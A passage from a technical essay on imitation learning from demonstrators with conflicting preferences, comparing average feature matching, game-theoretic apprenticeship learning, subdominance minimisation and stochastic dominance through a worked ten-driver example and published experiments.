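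Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment shows how averaging could fail demonstrators whose preferences differ more sharply. One of them drove in a simulator for two minutes in each of five styles. In the "nice" style the driver avoided collisions, and in the "nasty" style the driver hit as many cars as possible and was in a collision 11.7% of the time. The algorithm learned each style separately and reproduced both well, with collisions 0.01% and 13.3% of the time. If it had matched the two demonstrations pooled in equal parts, it would have aimed for collisions about 5.8% of the time, which is far too often for the nice driver and half as often as the nasty one wanted.

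### Playing against the worst-case weights

Average matching also copies mistakes. Suppose one of the eight fast drivers gets lost and takes 27 minutes at a risk of 6. The pooled mean becomes (13.7, 5), so the imitator's expected cost rises from 14.5 to 16.2 for type A and from 12.4 to 12.7 for type B. Syed and Schapire (2007) note in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* that Abbeel and Ng's theorem guarantees that the apprentice will do almost as well as the expert but "also almost as badly".

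Their remedy uses one more piece of knowledge, the sign of each weight. A developer may not know how drivers trade time against risk but can be fairly sure that they dislike both. Syed and Schapire write the features so that more is always better, which makes every weight zero or positive, and scale the weights to add up to 1. They then set up a game in which the learner chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights:

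v* = max over policies π of the min over weights w of [w·μ(π) − w·μ_E]

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the learner's advantage over the expert is smallest. So the learner chooses the policy that maximizes its smallest advantage on any feature. The value v* is never negative, because whatever weights the opponent announces, the best policy for those weights does at least as well as the expert. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner can secure the same value without knowing the weights in advance. When v* is positive, the learned policy beats the expert on every feature, and so under any weights with the right signs.

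The algorithm starts with equal weight on every feature and computes the best policy for those weights. It then lowers the relative weight of the features on which that policy does well compared with the expert, and repeats. Finally, it mixes all the policies it has found in equal parts. The number of rounds it needs grows as ln k, where k is the number of features, compared with k ln k for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

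Syed and Schapire tested their game-playing algorithm on a simulated three-lane highway. A fast expert who didn't care about collisions had 1.1 per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced that rate, while the game-playing algorithm drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road, with 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm copied this too. The game-playing algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions and never left the road. It did the same with no expert at all, so in this case the signs of the features almost entirely determined its behavior.

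With several demonstrators, the pooled mean takes the place of μ_E, and the learner's advantage is measured from (12, 5). If only the fast and slow roads exist, no mixture of them has both less time and less risk than that, so v* is 0 and the solution is again the 80 to 20 mixture. Things change if the learner also knows about the road with features (12, 1.5) that the ten drivers missed. Average matching would still aim for a risk of 5. The game's solution takes the fast road on 54% of trips and the new road on the rest, which improves on the pooled mean by about 1.08 on each feature. (Measuring risk on a different scale would change the mixture.)

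| Policy | Expected (minutes, risk) | Cost to type A | Cost to type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each driver's own demonstration | (10, 6) for A, (20, 1) for B | 13 | 6 |
| Average matching | (12, 5) | 14.5 | 12.4 |
| Game solution with the new road | (10.9, 3.9) | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| New road every time | (12, 1.5) | 12.75 | 5.4 |

Both types of driver do better under the game's solution than under average matching, and type A drivers do slightly better than in their own demonstrations. Type B drivers still do much worse than in theirs, although taking the new road every time would have satisfied both types. The learner does not choose that policy because it saves no time compared with the average, and the opponent could put all the weight on time. The calculation uses only the mean of the demonstrations, not each driver's own.

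Ziebart and colleagues (2022) raise a similar objection about differences in skill. When demonstrations vary widely in quality, an imitator that matches or beats the average may still perform poorly compared with the best ones. They report that their method outdid 78% of the demonstrations in a cursor-pointing task, while the maximum entropy method outdid 50%.

The developer may also be unsure of a feature's sign, in which case Syed and Schapire suggest including both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the algorithm goes back to mimicking the expert. Noothigattu and colleagues observe that with many demonstrators there may be no right sign, because some people may like a feature that others dislike. One passenger who enjoys a long drive would be enough to invalidate the guarantee for minutes.

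### Like-minded teachers

The strongest argument for matching the average comes from Noothigattu and colleagues, who treat the teachers' weights as noisy copies of one true set, w*, and score the imitator by w*. Teacher i behaves optimally for weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is a random error drawn independently from the same distribution for each teacher. They justify this with John Rawls's analogy between morality and grammar. Competent speakers share the rules of a language but make mistakes when they are distracted or forgetful, and perhaps people make similar mistakes in applying shared moral rules.

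Their benchmark is the uniform mixture, which follows one randomly chosen teacher throughout. Their Theorem 3.2 says that a policy matching the teachers' mean features earns nearly as much as this mixture. Suppose there are d features, each between −1 and 1, and w* has length at most 1. If the policy matches the mean features to within ε/3, its expected reward is within ε of the mixture's, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that the number of teachers is at least

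n = 72 × d × ln(2/δ) / (ε² × (1 − γ)²)

With ten features, an error of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the formula requires about 27 million teachers, each supplying one trajectory of at least 66 steps. Noothigattu and colleagues say that large pools are realistic and mention a system built on 1.3 million people's answers to ethical dilemmas, but that is only about a twentieth of the required number of teachers.

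However, 27 million teachers are sufficient but not necessary. The number comes from a worst-case inequality and allows only a tiny error relative to the total discounted reward, which can be as high as 31.6 in this setting. Allowing an error of 1, about 3% of that maximum, lowers the number to 266,000. In their experiments, Noothigattu and colleagues used just 50 teachers with 30 steps each, and the matching policy's reward was almost indistinguishable from the mixture's. I would use the formula to see how the requirement scales (ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many teachers), not to decide how much data to collect.

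This theorem allows the teachers to have any weights, even different ones, and w* to be any vector of length at most 1, so we can set w* to type B's weights, scaled down. The theorem then implies that the imitator serves a type B driver about as well as a randomly chosen driver would, as the example of the ten drivers showed.

The next step, showing that the mixture is good, depends on like-mindedness. Teacher i's policy is the best one under wᵢ, so it can be worse than the best policy under w* only because of the error ηᵢ. Noothigattu and colleagues show that this loss, measured under w*, is at most the length of ηᵢ times 2√d/(1 − γ). If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ on each weight, the expected loss is at most 2dσ/(1 − γ). Small errors in the weights therefore can't lead to disastrous policies.

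The bound is informative only when σ is below 1/√d. Above that, it exceeds 2√d/(1 − γ), the most that any two policies can differ under w*. If w* has length 1 and weights of equal size, each weight has size 1/√d, so the bound is uninformative when teachers' errors are as large as the weights.

Noothigattu and colleagues give an example showing that the order of the bound can't be improved. Only one feature truly matters, and one action provides dσ/2 of it. The other actions provide only worthless features, with one action for every combination of them. A typical teacher overvalues about half of the worthless features by roughly σ each, so the total error grows with the number of features. The action that provides exactly those overvalued features looks about as good as the right one or better, so a constant fraction of teachers choose it and get no true reward.

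They expect ordinary problems to be easier, and tested two on 10 × 10 grids. In the first, an agent fetches milk while trying to soothe crying babies and avoid disturbing quiet ones. The true weights are 1 for fetching milk, 0.5 for soothing crying babies and −0.5 for disturbing quiet ones. The mixture's reward fell from 3.93 at σ = 0.5 to 0.39 at σ = 1. In the second, a sailing task with ten features, it fell from 14.27 to 9.84, and with very large errors the mixture did about as well as moving at random.

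### Whether a learner can beat the mixture

Adding more teachers doesn't close the gap between the mixture and the best policy, because new teachers make the same kinds of errors. Noothigattu and colleagues argue that in the worst case no algorithm can close it, even with unlimited data.

Their construction has one state, three actions and two features. Action a is a compromise that scores (0.5, 0.5) on the features, while b scores (1, −δ/2) and c scores (−δ/2, 1), where δ is now a positive number that sets how lopsided b and c are. If the true weights on the two features are equal, a is best. But errors lead many teachers to give one feature too much weight, so they choose b or c. For suitable weights and δ, exactly a third of the teachers choose each action.

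Noothigattu and colleagues then add two more pairs of features and rotate the roles, so that b is the compromise on the second pair and c on the third. If only one pair matters, the learner observes each action a third of the time, whichever pair it is. Any policy gives at least one action a probability of a third or less. If that action is the best one, the policy does no better than the mixture.

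This proof has a gap because it assumes that teachers ignore the four features with no true weight, while the model adds an error to the weight of every feature. With errors on all six, the three actions are equally exposed to error, and the best one also has a real advantage. More than a third of the teachers therefore choose it, and a learner can identify it by counting their choices. The proof establishes the impossibility for teachers who misjudge only the features that matter, but not for the model as stated.

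The same paper shows how a learner can do better than the average. If it knows the distribution of the errors, it can search for the true weights that would lead teachers to choose each action as often as they did. Noothigattu and colleagues tried this with 500 simulated teachers on a two-feature version of the three-action problem. At low values of δ, teachers chose the best action so rarely that picking the most common choice failed every time. The search still found the best action in every run, except when δ was very close to zero. This approach requires a single state and a good model of people's errors, and the paper offers no equivalent for longer tasks.

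### When the average is defensible

Suppose the ten drivers share the same true weights, which are the average of their individual weights. Under these weights, the fast route scores 13.2 and the slow route 17.6, where lower is better. An imitator that matches the average demonstrator scores 14.1, which is 0.9 worse than always taking the fast route. It repeats the type B drivers' mistake on one trip in five, but the loss is small. Type B drivers have no reason to object to the fast route on the other four trips, because by assumption they would choose it themselves if they judged time and risk correctly.

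If their caution is a preference, that reasoning fails. The expected cost to a type B driver is 12.4 regardless of how the imitator scores under the average weights, and no driver has those weights. The theorems about like-minded teachers remain true, but they describe performance on a reward function that there is no longer any reason to consider the right one.

The best evidence on how often disagreement is mere noise comes from people who judge the outputs of language models. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of annotators' disagreements into ten categories. Contrary to the common assumption that disagreements are noise, most came from factors such as underspecified tasks and differing tastes in response style. Differences in taste resemble the difference between A and B, but annotators who read an underspecified request differently might agree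 once someone clarified it. An average of their answers may suit neither reading. These annotators were comparing responses, not demonstrating a task, so the proportions may not carry over to drivers or robot operators.

Even when demonstrators share an aim, pooling helps only if their errors are small and differ from person to person. If all ten drivers underestimate the risk of the fast road, the pooled mean contains that mistake in full, and adding ten million more drivers like them won't remove it. Noothigattu and colleagues similarly warn in their ethics statement that learning from teachers may lead to undesirable behaviour if the teachers' values aren't centred on a reasonable moral system, so the teachers should be chosen carefully.

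## Outperforming every demonstration

Average matching compares the imitator with the mean trip, so each driver's trip makes up only a tenth of the target. In their 2022 work on subdominance, Ziebart and colleagues compare the imitator with each trip separately. They call behaviour "superhuman" if it is at least as good as every trip on every feature, and argue that this is the ideal goal of imitation learning. This goal is useful when demonstrators disagree because it doesn't require knowing how any of them weighs time against risk.

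### Better on every feature

Suppose the features are things people want less of, like minutes and risk. Behaviour x Pareto-dominates demonstration d if fₖ(x) ≤ fₖ(d) for every feature k. Ziebart and colleagues prove that x then costs the demonstrator no more than d did, whatever non-negative weights the demonstrator has. The proof multiplies each inequality by the demonstrator's weight on that feature and adds the results:

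w₁f₁(x) + w₂f₂(x) + … ≤ w₁f₁(d) + w₂f₂(d) + …

The argument requires only that no weight is negative, since a negative weight would reverse an inequality. It applies to each demonstration separately, so each can have its own weights. For example, a driver may weigh time more heavily on a Monday than on a Sunday. An imitator that dominates every demonstration in the pool therefore meets the own-demonstration benchmark for every demonstrator. *Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) extends the guarantee beyond weighted sums to any cost function that never falls when a feature rises.

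In the ten-driver example, a new road with features (9, 1) would dominate both existing routes. It would be quicker and safer than the fast route, and quicker than the slow route and just as safe. It would lower the cost from 13 to 9.5 for type A drivers and from 6 to 3.8 for type B drivers.

If the new road's features were (11, 1.5) instead, it would be a minute slower than the fast route and slightly riskier than the slow one, so it would dominate neither. But its weighted total of minutes and risk would be 11 + 0.75 = 11.75 for type A drivers and 2.2 + 3 = 5.2 for type B drivers, so all ten would prefer it to their own trips. Dominance is sufficient for an improvement but not necessary. It becomes necessary only if the guarantee has to cover all non-negative weights, because a driver who cared only about minutes would be worse off on the new road than on the fast route.

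Not knowing the weights therefore rules out many good roads. A road with a risk of 1 dominates both routes only if it takes at most 10 minutes, but both types of driver would accept it if it took up to 12.5 minutes.

One unusual demonstration can make dominance much harder. If an eleventh driver makes the journey in 8 minutes at a risk of 30, the imitator has to match a time of 8 minutes instead of 10, still at a risk of 1, even though none of the other drivers would want the eleventh driver's trip. Ziebart and colleagues acknowledge that the set of policies that dominate every demonstration shrinks as demonstrations accumulate and can become empty.

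### Measuring the shortfall

Because full dominance is often impossible, Ziebart and colleagues minimise subdominance instead. For feature k, the subdominance of behaviour x with respect to demonstration d is

[αₖ × (fₖ(x) − fₖ(d)) + βₖ]₊

where [z]₊ means z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. This shape, flat and then rising, is called a hinge. The slope αₖ sets how steeply the penalty rises, and βₖ is a margin. With no margin, the penalty is zero whenever the imitator does at least as well as the demonstration on that feature. With βₖ = 1, the value used in training, the penalty disappears only when the imitator is ahead by 1/αₖ. The margin is there for the sake of new demonstrations, since an imitator that barely beats the ones it trained on would lose to slightly better ones.

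The subdominance is then either the sum of the penalties for each feature or the largest of them. A trip with features (12, 7) takes two minutes longer than the fast route and carries one more unit of risk, so with slopes of 1 and no margin its subdominance is 3 in the sum form and 2 in the maximum form. A relative version replaces the difference fₖ(x) − fₖ(d) with fₖ(x)/fₖ(d) − 1.

The table gives the scores of four roads, calculated with slopes of 1 and no margin. The sum and maximum forms give the same scores because no road falls short of a demonstration on more than one feature.

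| Road (minutes, risk) | Against a fast trip | Against a slow trip | Average over the pool | Average, relative version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast (10, 6) | 0 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Slow (20, 1) | 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 0.8 |
| New (11, 1.5) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
| New (9, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the (9, 1) road doesn't exist, the (11, 1.5) road, which everyone likes, has the lowest average. But in the absolute version it wins only narrowly. If one driver in ten were type B rather than two in ten, the (11, 1.5) road would score 0.95 and the fast road 0.5, so the imitator would take the fast road, which is worse for both types. In the relative version the (11, 1.5) road would still win easily. The result therefore depends on the version and on the slopes, which here treat a minute and a unit of risk as equally important.

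Ziebart and colleagues prove that the sum form of subdominance, without a margin, is the largest amount by which x's cost could exceed d's under any weights between 0 and αₖ. When the (11, 1.5) road is compared with a fast trip, the worst weights are (1, 0). A driver with those weights cares only about time and loses one minute, whereas a real type A driver gains 1.25. For the comparison with a slow trip, the worst weights are (0, 1), which give a loss of 0.5. Type B's weight on risk is above the cap of 1, but halving both of B's weights brings them within the limits without changing any of B's choices, and B then gains 0.4.

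Another of their results explains why bad demonstrations do little harm. The (11, 1.5) road takes one minute longer than a fast trip and has 4.5 units less risk, so the distance between them is 5.5. A learner that minimised this distance would move towards the fast trip's risk as well as its speed, whereas subdominance counts only the extra minute. The road beats the lost driver's trip (27 minutes, risk of 6) by a wide margin on both features, so the subdominance for that trip is zero and, unlike in average matching, the trip has no effect on the imitator.

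### The training loop

The 2022 method keeps two sets of numbers, the slopes αₖ and a set of cost weights wₖ. The cost weights are not an estimate of anyone's preferences. They are settings for a planner, and the learner adjusts them until the planner produces behaviour with low subdominance. Each round has four steps:

1. Find the behaviour with the lowest cost under the current weights, using a planner or reinforcement learning.
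2. For each feature, list the demonstrations that this behaviour doesn't beat by the full margin. Ziebart and colleagues call them support vectors, a term from an older classification method that also depends on only a few of its training examples.
3. Adjust each slope. A support vector that the behaviour beats pushes the slope up, which narrows the margin, and one that beats the behaviour pushes it down.
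4. Increase the cost weight wₖ for each support vector on feature k, by a factor that grows with αₖ. In the next round, the planner will then try harder to reduce that feature.

Demonstrations that are not support vectors do not affect what the imitator learns. If the imitator beats every demonstrated trip on risk by a comfortable margin but many trips beat it on time, the weight on time rises and the next plan is faster.

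Memarrast and colleagues later found a direct way to calculate the best slope. They sort the demonstrations from best to worst on the feature and go down the list until the average so far is no better than the imitator's value. The margin then extends to the last demonstration reached. This description omits a small correction that keeps the slopes from growing too large. For the (11, 1.5) road, the sorted times are eight of 10 minutes and two of 20. The first nine average 11.1 minutes, which is no better than the imitator's 11, so the margin extends to 20 minutes. It is therefore 9 minutes wide, with a slope of 1/9.

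This calculation can work against minorities. The fast road has a risk of 6, which is above the average of 5 for all ten trips, so the search reaches the end of the list without stopping and the best slope for risk is zero. The penalty for risk is then 1 for every demonstration, however dangerous the road, so choosing a slightly safer road doesn't lower the loss. Shah and colleagues describe a zero slope as a degenerate local optimum. They suggest starting from a policy that is already at least as good as the pool's average on each feature, or keeping the slopes above zero. The problem arises easily with two groups of demonstrators, because the majority's behaviour is worse than average on whatever the minority does better.

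### Twenty people pointing at targets

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on recordings of 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to 300 targets. The targets were circles with a radius of 10, 20 or 40 pixels, at least 200 pixels from the starting point. The six features were sums of squared position, velocity and acceleration, along the line to the target and at right angles to it. The learner trained on 200 of the tasks, using the relative version so that long and short movements would have similar influence.

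On the other 100 tasks, the imitator dominated 78% of the human demonstrations, against 50% for the lowest-cost path under the maximum entropy method's cost function. The maximum entropy method was fitted to everything people did, including their wobbles, whereas the subdominance method focused on the trade-off between getting close to the target soon and moving gently.

To test whether the maximum entropy method needed cleaner data, the researchers deleted the slowest demonstrations from its training set, which raised its score to at most 72%. The same deletions gradually worsened the subdominance method's results by removing some of its support vectors, and maximum entropy was ahead once 70% of the training demonstrations were gone. When the researchers removed slow demonstrations from the test set too, the subdominance method kept its lead at every level of cleaning. Cleaning by speed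 is also a poor fit for tasks where speed is only one of several things people care about, because it removes the demonstrations of cautious people.

The study is good evidence that people leave a lot of room for improvement in a simple motor skill. It is weaker evidence about conflicting values, because all 20 people had the same goal of reaching the target. The 78% is a share of demonstrations, not people, so the other 22% could be everyone's best attempts or could come mostly from a few people with an unusual style. The second possibility would matter much more to a developer worried about minorities.

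### How well dominance generalises

Ziebart and colleagues give two lower bounds on γ, the share of new demonstrations that the imitator will dominate. One uses the number of support vectors. If S of the N training demonstrations are support vectors on at least one feature, then on average

γ ≥ 1 − S/N

With 200 demonstrations and 30 support vectors, the imitator should dominate at least 85% of new demonstrations. The proof relies on leaving out one demonstration, retraining, and checking whether the new imitator dominates it. If the demonstration isn't a support vector, retraining produces the same imitator, which already dominated it. The check can therefore fail only for the 30 support vectors, which are 15% of the demonstrations. This bound holds for the maximum form of subdominance, while the sum form gives a separate bound for each feature.

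Memarrast and colleagues later added conditions to this argument. The set of achievable feature values must be convex, meaning any blend of two achievable values is also achievable, and training must find the global minimum. They concede that this may be unrealistic for a neural network with many layers.

The other bound uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the subdominance across the training demonstrations, and applies when μ is below 1:

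γ ≥ 1 − 1/N − ((N² − 1)/N²) × σ²/(1 − μ)²

With a margin of 1, any demonstration that the imitator fails to match on some feature has a subdominance above 1. If the mean subdominance and its standard deviation are small, few demonstrations can exceed 1. For 100 demonstrations with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2, the bound is about 93%. If the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.4, it falls to 35%.

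Both bounds apply to a demonstration drawn at random from the population that supplied the training data. In a population like the ten drivers, an imitator could dominate 80% of new trips by dominating every type A trip and no type B trip. A developer should therefore compute the dominated share for each demonstrator, or at least for each suspected group, before relying on the overall figure.

### Fairness measures as features

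Memarrast and colleagues apply the same idea to decisions about people when stakeholders disagree about what is fair. Suppose several of them jointly decide who gets a loan. One may want equal approval rates across groups, another equal error rates, and a third may care mostly about accuracy. No set of decisions can satisfy all the common definitions of fairness at once, and asking each stakeholder for their preferred trade-off doesn't settle whose preference should count for more. Memarrast and colleagues instead aim for decisions that beat the existing ones on every measure as often as possible.

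A demonstration here is a complete set of past decisions, and its features are four measures of how bad those decisions are. One is the prediction error. The other three are gaps between two groups in the rate of positive decisions (demographic parity), in true and false positive rates (equalised odds), and in how often positive and negative predictions are correct (predictive rate parity). Training a logistic regression model involves sampling decisions from it, computing their subdominance, and shifting the model away from samples with high subdominance.

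The experiments used two standard datasets. Adult has census records for 45,222 people, and the task is to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, with groups defined by gender. COMPAS has 6,172 records for predicting reoffending, with groups defined by race. For each dataset, the researchers used an existing fairness algorithm to generate 50 sets of reference decisions, either from clean data or from data with 20% of the labels and group memberships randomly flipped. The table shows how many of the reference sets each method beat on all four measures.

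| Method | Adult, clean | Adult, noisy | COMPAS, clean | COMPAS, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subdominance | 96% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Optimiser for three fairness measures | 42% | 0% | 18% | 18% |
| Post-processing, demographic parity | 16% | 86% | 100% | 80% |
| Post-processing, equalised odds | 0% | 66% | 100% | 88% |
| Robust log-loss, either of the two measures | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The subdominance method does consistently well, although two much simpler methods match it on the clean COMPAS data. It also gives up a little accuracy, with an error of 21.1% on the clean Adult data compared with 19.6% for the optimiser, which had larger gaps on all three fairness measures.

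These reference decisions are a poor stand-in for stakeholders who disagree. Within each dataset, a single algorithm pursuing a single definition of fairness made all 50 sets, so they differ only because of random splits and noise. The algorithm also trained on half as much data as the methods it was compared with. Memarrast and colleagues plan to test the approach on human decisions. They also say that if the right trade-off is known, or stakeholders can state it, optimising it directly should give better results. The (11, 1.5) road is an example, since anyone who knows both types' weights can see that it suits everybody.

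### Acceptable to the demonstrator

Shah and colleagues formalise the idea that people settle for good enough by representing a demonstrator's standards as a set of aspirations. Each aspiration has cost weights and a threshold, and applies to a trip or part of a trip. Behaviour is acceptable if its cost is below the threshold for every aspiration. The learner never observes the aspirations, but the demonstrator's behaviour presumably met them, so behaviour that dominates it must meet them too.

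Acceptability can be much easier to reach than dominance. If a type A driver is content with any trip costing less than 15, even average matching, at 14.5, is good enough on average. The learner can't know this without knowing the threshold, so Shah and colleagues count only the trips where dominance guarantees acceptance.

Their method runs the current policy, measures the subdominance of the resulting trajectory, and uses reinforcement learning to make trajectories with high subdominance less likely. It has no separate cost function. A variant compares short pieces of trajectories that begin in the same state. This helps when a driver gets lost for ten minutes and then drives superbly. The whole trip is easy to dominate, so it would have no influence on the policy, but comparing pieces lets the imitator learn from the second half.

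The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and controlling three walking or running robots. For each task, they took 100 demonstrations from a partly trained agent. The baselines were behavioural cloning; GAIL, which trains a classifier to distinguish the imitator from the demonstrators and rewards the imitator when the classifier fails; AIRL, a related method that also recovers a reward; and T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. They scored each method by dividing how often the imitator's trajectory dominated a demonstration by how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. A score of 2 means the imitator was guaranteed to be acceptable twice as often as another demonstrator would be.

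| Task | Subdominance | GAIL | Behavioural cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2.64 | 2.24 | 0.19 |
| Lunar lander | 1.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hopping robot | 1.63 | 6.40 | 0.00 |
| Running robot | 1.93 | 3.99 | 0.00 |
| Walking robot | 1.44 | 0.00 | 8.73 |

AIRL scored above 0.1 only on the running robot (1.12), and T-REX never did. On the cart, T-REX kept the pole up almost perfectly but moved the cart far more than the demonstrators had. Subdominance was the only approach to score above 1 on every task, although a baseline beat it on three of the five. The scores are ratios, so they don't show the underlying rate. When there are several features, demonstrations may rarely dominate one another, in which case an imitator that scores 2 would still rarely dominate them.

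A policy can evidently dominate many demonstrations on the chosen features and still earn a low true reward, which the learners never saw. Despite their high scores, GAIL's hopping robot earned a true reward of 601, compared with 858 for held-out demonstrations, and the cloned walking robot earned 526, compared with 891. The subdominance policy exceeded the demonstrations' average true reward on all five tasks, earning 1,470 on hopping and 1,688 on walking.

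Shah and colleagues describe one way this happens. Suppose each step adds a penalty of 10. A demonstration that succeeds in four steps has a total penalty of 40, and an imitator that succeeds in six has 60. An imitator that fails after three steps has a penalty of 30, so it dominates the successful demonstration. When the features favor early failure like this and training starts from a random policy, the researchers add a fixed penalty for each step missing from a short trajectory. They don't say whether early failures explain the baselines' high scores, but that would fit the low rewards.

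In a separate test, people landed the spacecraft with a game controller. The main version of the method averaged 193, compared with 173 for the people and −75 for the best baseline. Four other versions did much worse, averaging between −487 and 6. The simulated demonstrators in each task all learned from the same reward function, so this study, like the other two, doesn't test the method on demonstrators known to want different things. Shah and colleagues list tasks where acceptability is subjective as future work.

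### Missing features and unknown signs

The theorem holds only if the features include everything the demonstrators care about and every demonstrator wants less of each feature. As with the game-playing algorithm, the guarantee fails if even one passenger enjoys a long drive. Including both minutes and negative minutes as features doesn't help, because the imitator would then have to take exactly as long as every demonstration. Memarrast and colleagues see some benefit in fixing the sign of each feature, because a stakeholder who wants bad outcomes for a particular group then gets no guarantee.

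A longer list of features protects more people but makes dominance rarer. If the (9, 1) road has a toll and the others are free, the road no longer dominates either of them once money is on the list. An imitator that beats a random demonstration 95% of the time on each feature, independently, dominates 90% of demonstrations with two features, 74% with six and 36% with twenty. Real features are usually correlated, which raises these percentages. In the cursor study, beating people on squared velocity often meant beating them on squared acceleration as well.

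Leaving out a feature causes a problem that is harder to notice. Suppose a driver takes a road with features (25, 7) because it goes past her mother's house. The fast route is 15 minutes quicker and slightly safer, so it dominates her trip on the measured features. Her demonstration then has as little influence as the lost driver's, and she appears incompetent. The mechanism that protects the imitator from bad driving also removes her preference, and a developer who looks only at the dominance figures will count her as satisfied.

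Memarrast and colleagues accept this limit and write that their classifier will be "oblivious" to fairness concepts outside the chosen measures. They also warn that if the past decisions were not well-intentioned, a classifier could beat them on every fairness measure and still not be fair enough. Ziebart and colleagues left learning the features to later work. Shah and colleagues attempted it by training a small neural network to produce three cost features from pairwise comparisons between acceptable and unacceptable demonstrations. Imitators trained on the learned features scored between 1.46 and 2.24 on the original hand-picked features. Shah and colleagues take this as some evidence that the learner needn't know the demonstrators' features, though they offer no formal guarantee.

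I find the lunar lander result hard to reconcile with that optimism. The imitator with learned features had the highest acceptability score of any method on that task, 2.24, but its average reward was −269, compared with 113 for the demonstrations. The approach also relies on someone to judge which demonstrations are acceptable. A judge who doesn't know about the driver's mother would probably mark her trip as bad.

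Luck is a further problem because the 2022 derivation assumes that actions have predictable results. If traffic varies, a driver who happens to meet only green lights sets a time that even an excellent imitator can't reliably match. Ziebart and colleagues suggest using each demonstrator's average over repeated trips, but leave open the case where each person makes only one trip.

### When the imitator cannot dominate everyone

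When no behaviour dominates the whole pool of demonstrations, minimising the maximum form of subdominance maximises the share that the imitator dominates. Ziebart and colleagues prove this in a consistency theorem, which assumes unlimited data and a learner that can stretch or compress the scale of each feature, as long as larger values stay larger. They present the result as a strength because some older margin-based methods can miss even the most common choice when no choice has a majority.

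In the proof, stretching the scale can move every demonstration that the imitator beats beyond the margin, where its penalty is 0. Compressing the scale can bring the penalty for every other demonstration down to 1. The penalty is then the same whether the imitator falls slightly short of a demonstration or does far worse, so the learner has no reason to limit the harm to a demonstrator it fails to dominate.

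Suppose the available roads are the fast one, the slow one and the (11, 1.5) road. Counting ties, the fast road dominates eight of the ten trips, the slow road two and the (11, 1.5) road none. (The proof excludes exact ties, but an imitator could avoid them by driving the fast road slightly faster and more safely than the eight drivers did.) The ideal learner maximises the share of demonstrations it dominates, so it always takes the fast road. But all ten drivers would prefer the (11, 1.5) road to the fast one. Type B drivers have a loss of 14 on the fast road and 5.2 on the (11, 1.5) road. For type A drivers, the losses are 13 and 11.75.

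In the sum form, the ideal learner takes the share of demonstrations it equals or beats on each feature and maximises the sum of these shares. The fast road scores 1 for time and 0.8 for risk, a total of 1.8. The slow road totals 1.2 and the (11, 1.5) road 1.0, so the learner still chooses the fast road.

A real learner with limited data and fixed scales may do better, as it did with slopes of 1, where the (11, 1.5) road narrowly won. But that result required type B drivers to make up at least 18% of the pool. Randomising between roads doesn't help the minority either. The loss is an average over trips, so a mixture never scores better than the best road in it, and the learner gains nothing by taking the slow road even occasionally. Farajzadeh and colleagues, including Ziebart, later turned to stochastic dominance instead.

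## Giving each group its share when no one behaviour suits all

When no single route suits everyone, an imitator can still take different routes on different trips. Suppose it reproduces the ten drivers' pool exactly, taking the fast route on 80% of trips and the slow route on the rest. Subdominance compares each of its trips with every demonstration, so this imitator scores 2.4 (with slopes of 1), worse than the 1.0 for one that always takes the fast route. First-order stochastic dominance instead compares the imitator's full set of trips with the pool's. The slow trips then count in the imitator's favour, because they supply something that type B drivers would otherwise lose.

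### Comparing whole distributions

Scoring every trip in the pool with one driver's reward function gives a distribution of rewards, and scoring the imitator's trips gives another. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the usual definition. A random reward X first-order stochastically dominates a random reward Y if

F_X(z) ≤ F_Y(z) for every number z

where F_X(z) is the probability that X is at most z. With costs, the inequality turns round: for every amount c, the imitator must be at least as likely as the pool to keep the cost at or below c.

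Under type B's weights, 20% of the pool's trips have a cost of 6 and 80% have a cost of 14. An imitator that always takes type A's route never achieves a cost of 6, so it fails type B's test, although it passes type A's. An imitator that copies the 80:20 mix of routes passes both tests.

Wu and colleagues also quote a theorem by Hadar and Russell (1969) that explains why an economist would care about this definition. X dominates Y exactly when the expected value of u(X) is at least that of u(Y) for every function u that never falls as the reward rises. One such function is 1 if the trip costs at most c and 0 otherwise, and its expected value is the probability that the trip costs at most c. Any other non-decreasing function is a sum of steps like this one, or close to such a sum, so if X does at least as well as Y at every threshold c, it does at least as well for every u.

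Dominance is a stricter test than comparing averages, as the road with features (12, 5) shows. This road costs a type B driver 12.4 every time, the same as the pool's average. A type B driver who judges trips by the square of their cost, and so especially hates bad ones, prefers this road to the pool (an average squared cost of 154 against 164). A type B driver who is satisfied only by a cost of 6 or less prefers the pool, which satisfies them one time in five. The two drivers rank individual trips identically but disagree about gambles. Dominance requires the imitator to do at least as well as the pool by both drivers' standards, so the (12, 5) road fails. An imitator that passes also does at least as well as the pool on average, because u can be the reward itself.

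If people have personal standards of acceptability, as Shah and colleagues suggest, an imitator that dominates the pool is at least as likely as the pool to meet a driver's threshold. The developer doesn't need to know the threshold.

### Finding the pairing

The one-to-one pairing of trips described earlier gives an equivalent definition of dominance. Probability theorists express this definition with a coupling, a joint distribution whose marginals are the two distributions being compared. *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024) builds on this definition.

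For one driver's reward function, we can find the pairing by sorting the imitator's ten trips and the pool's ten trips separately from best to worst, then comparing the trips at each rank. If any complete pairing exists, the pool's k best trips have k different partners among the imitator's trips that are at least as good. The imitator's k-th best trip must therefore be at least as good as the pool's k-th best, so pairing trips of equal rank also works.

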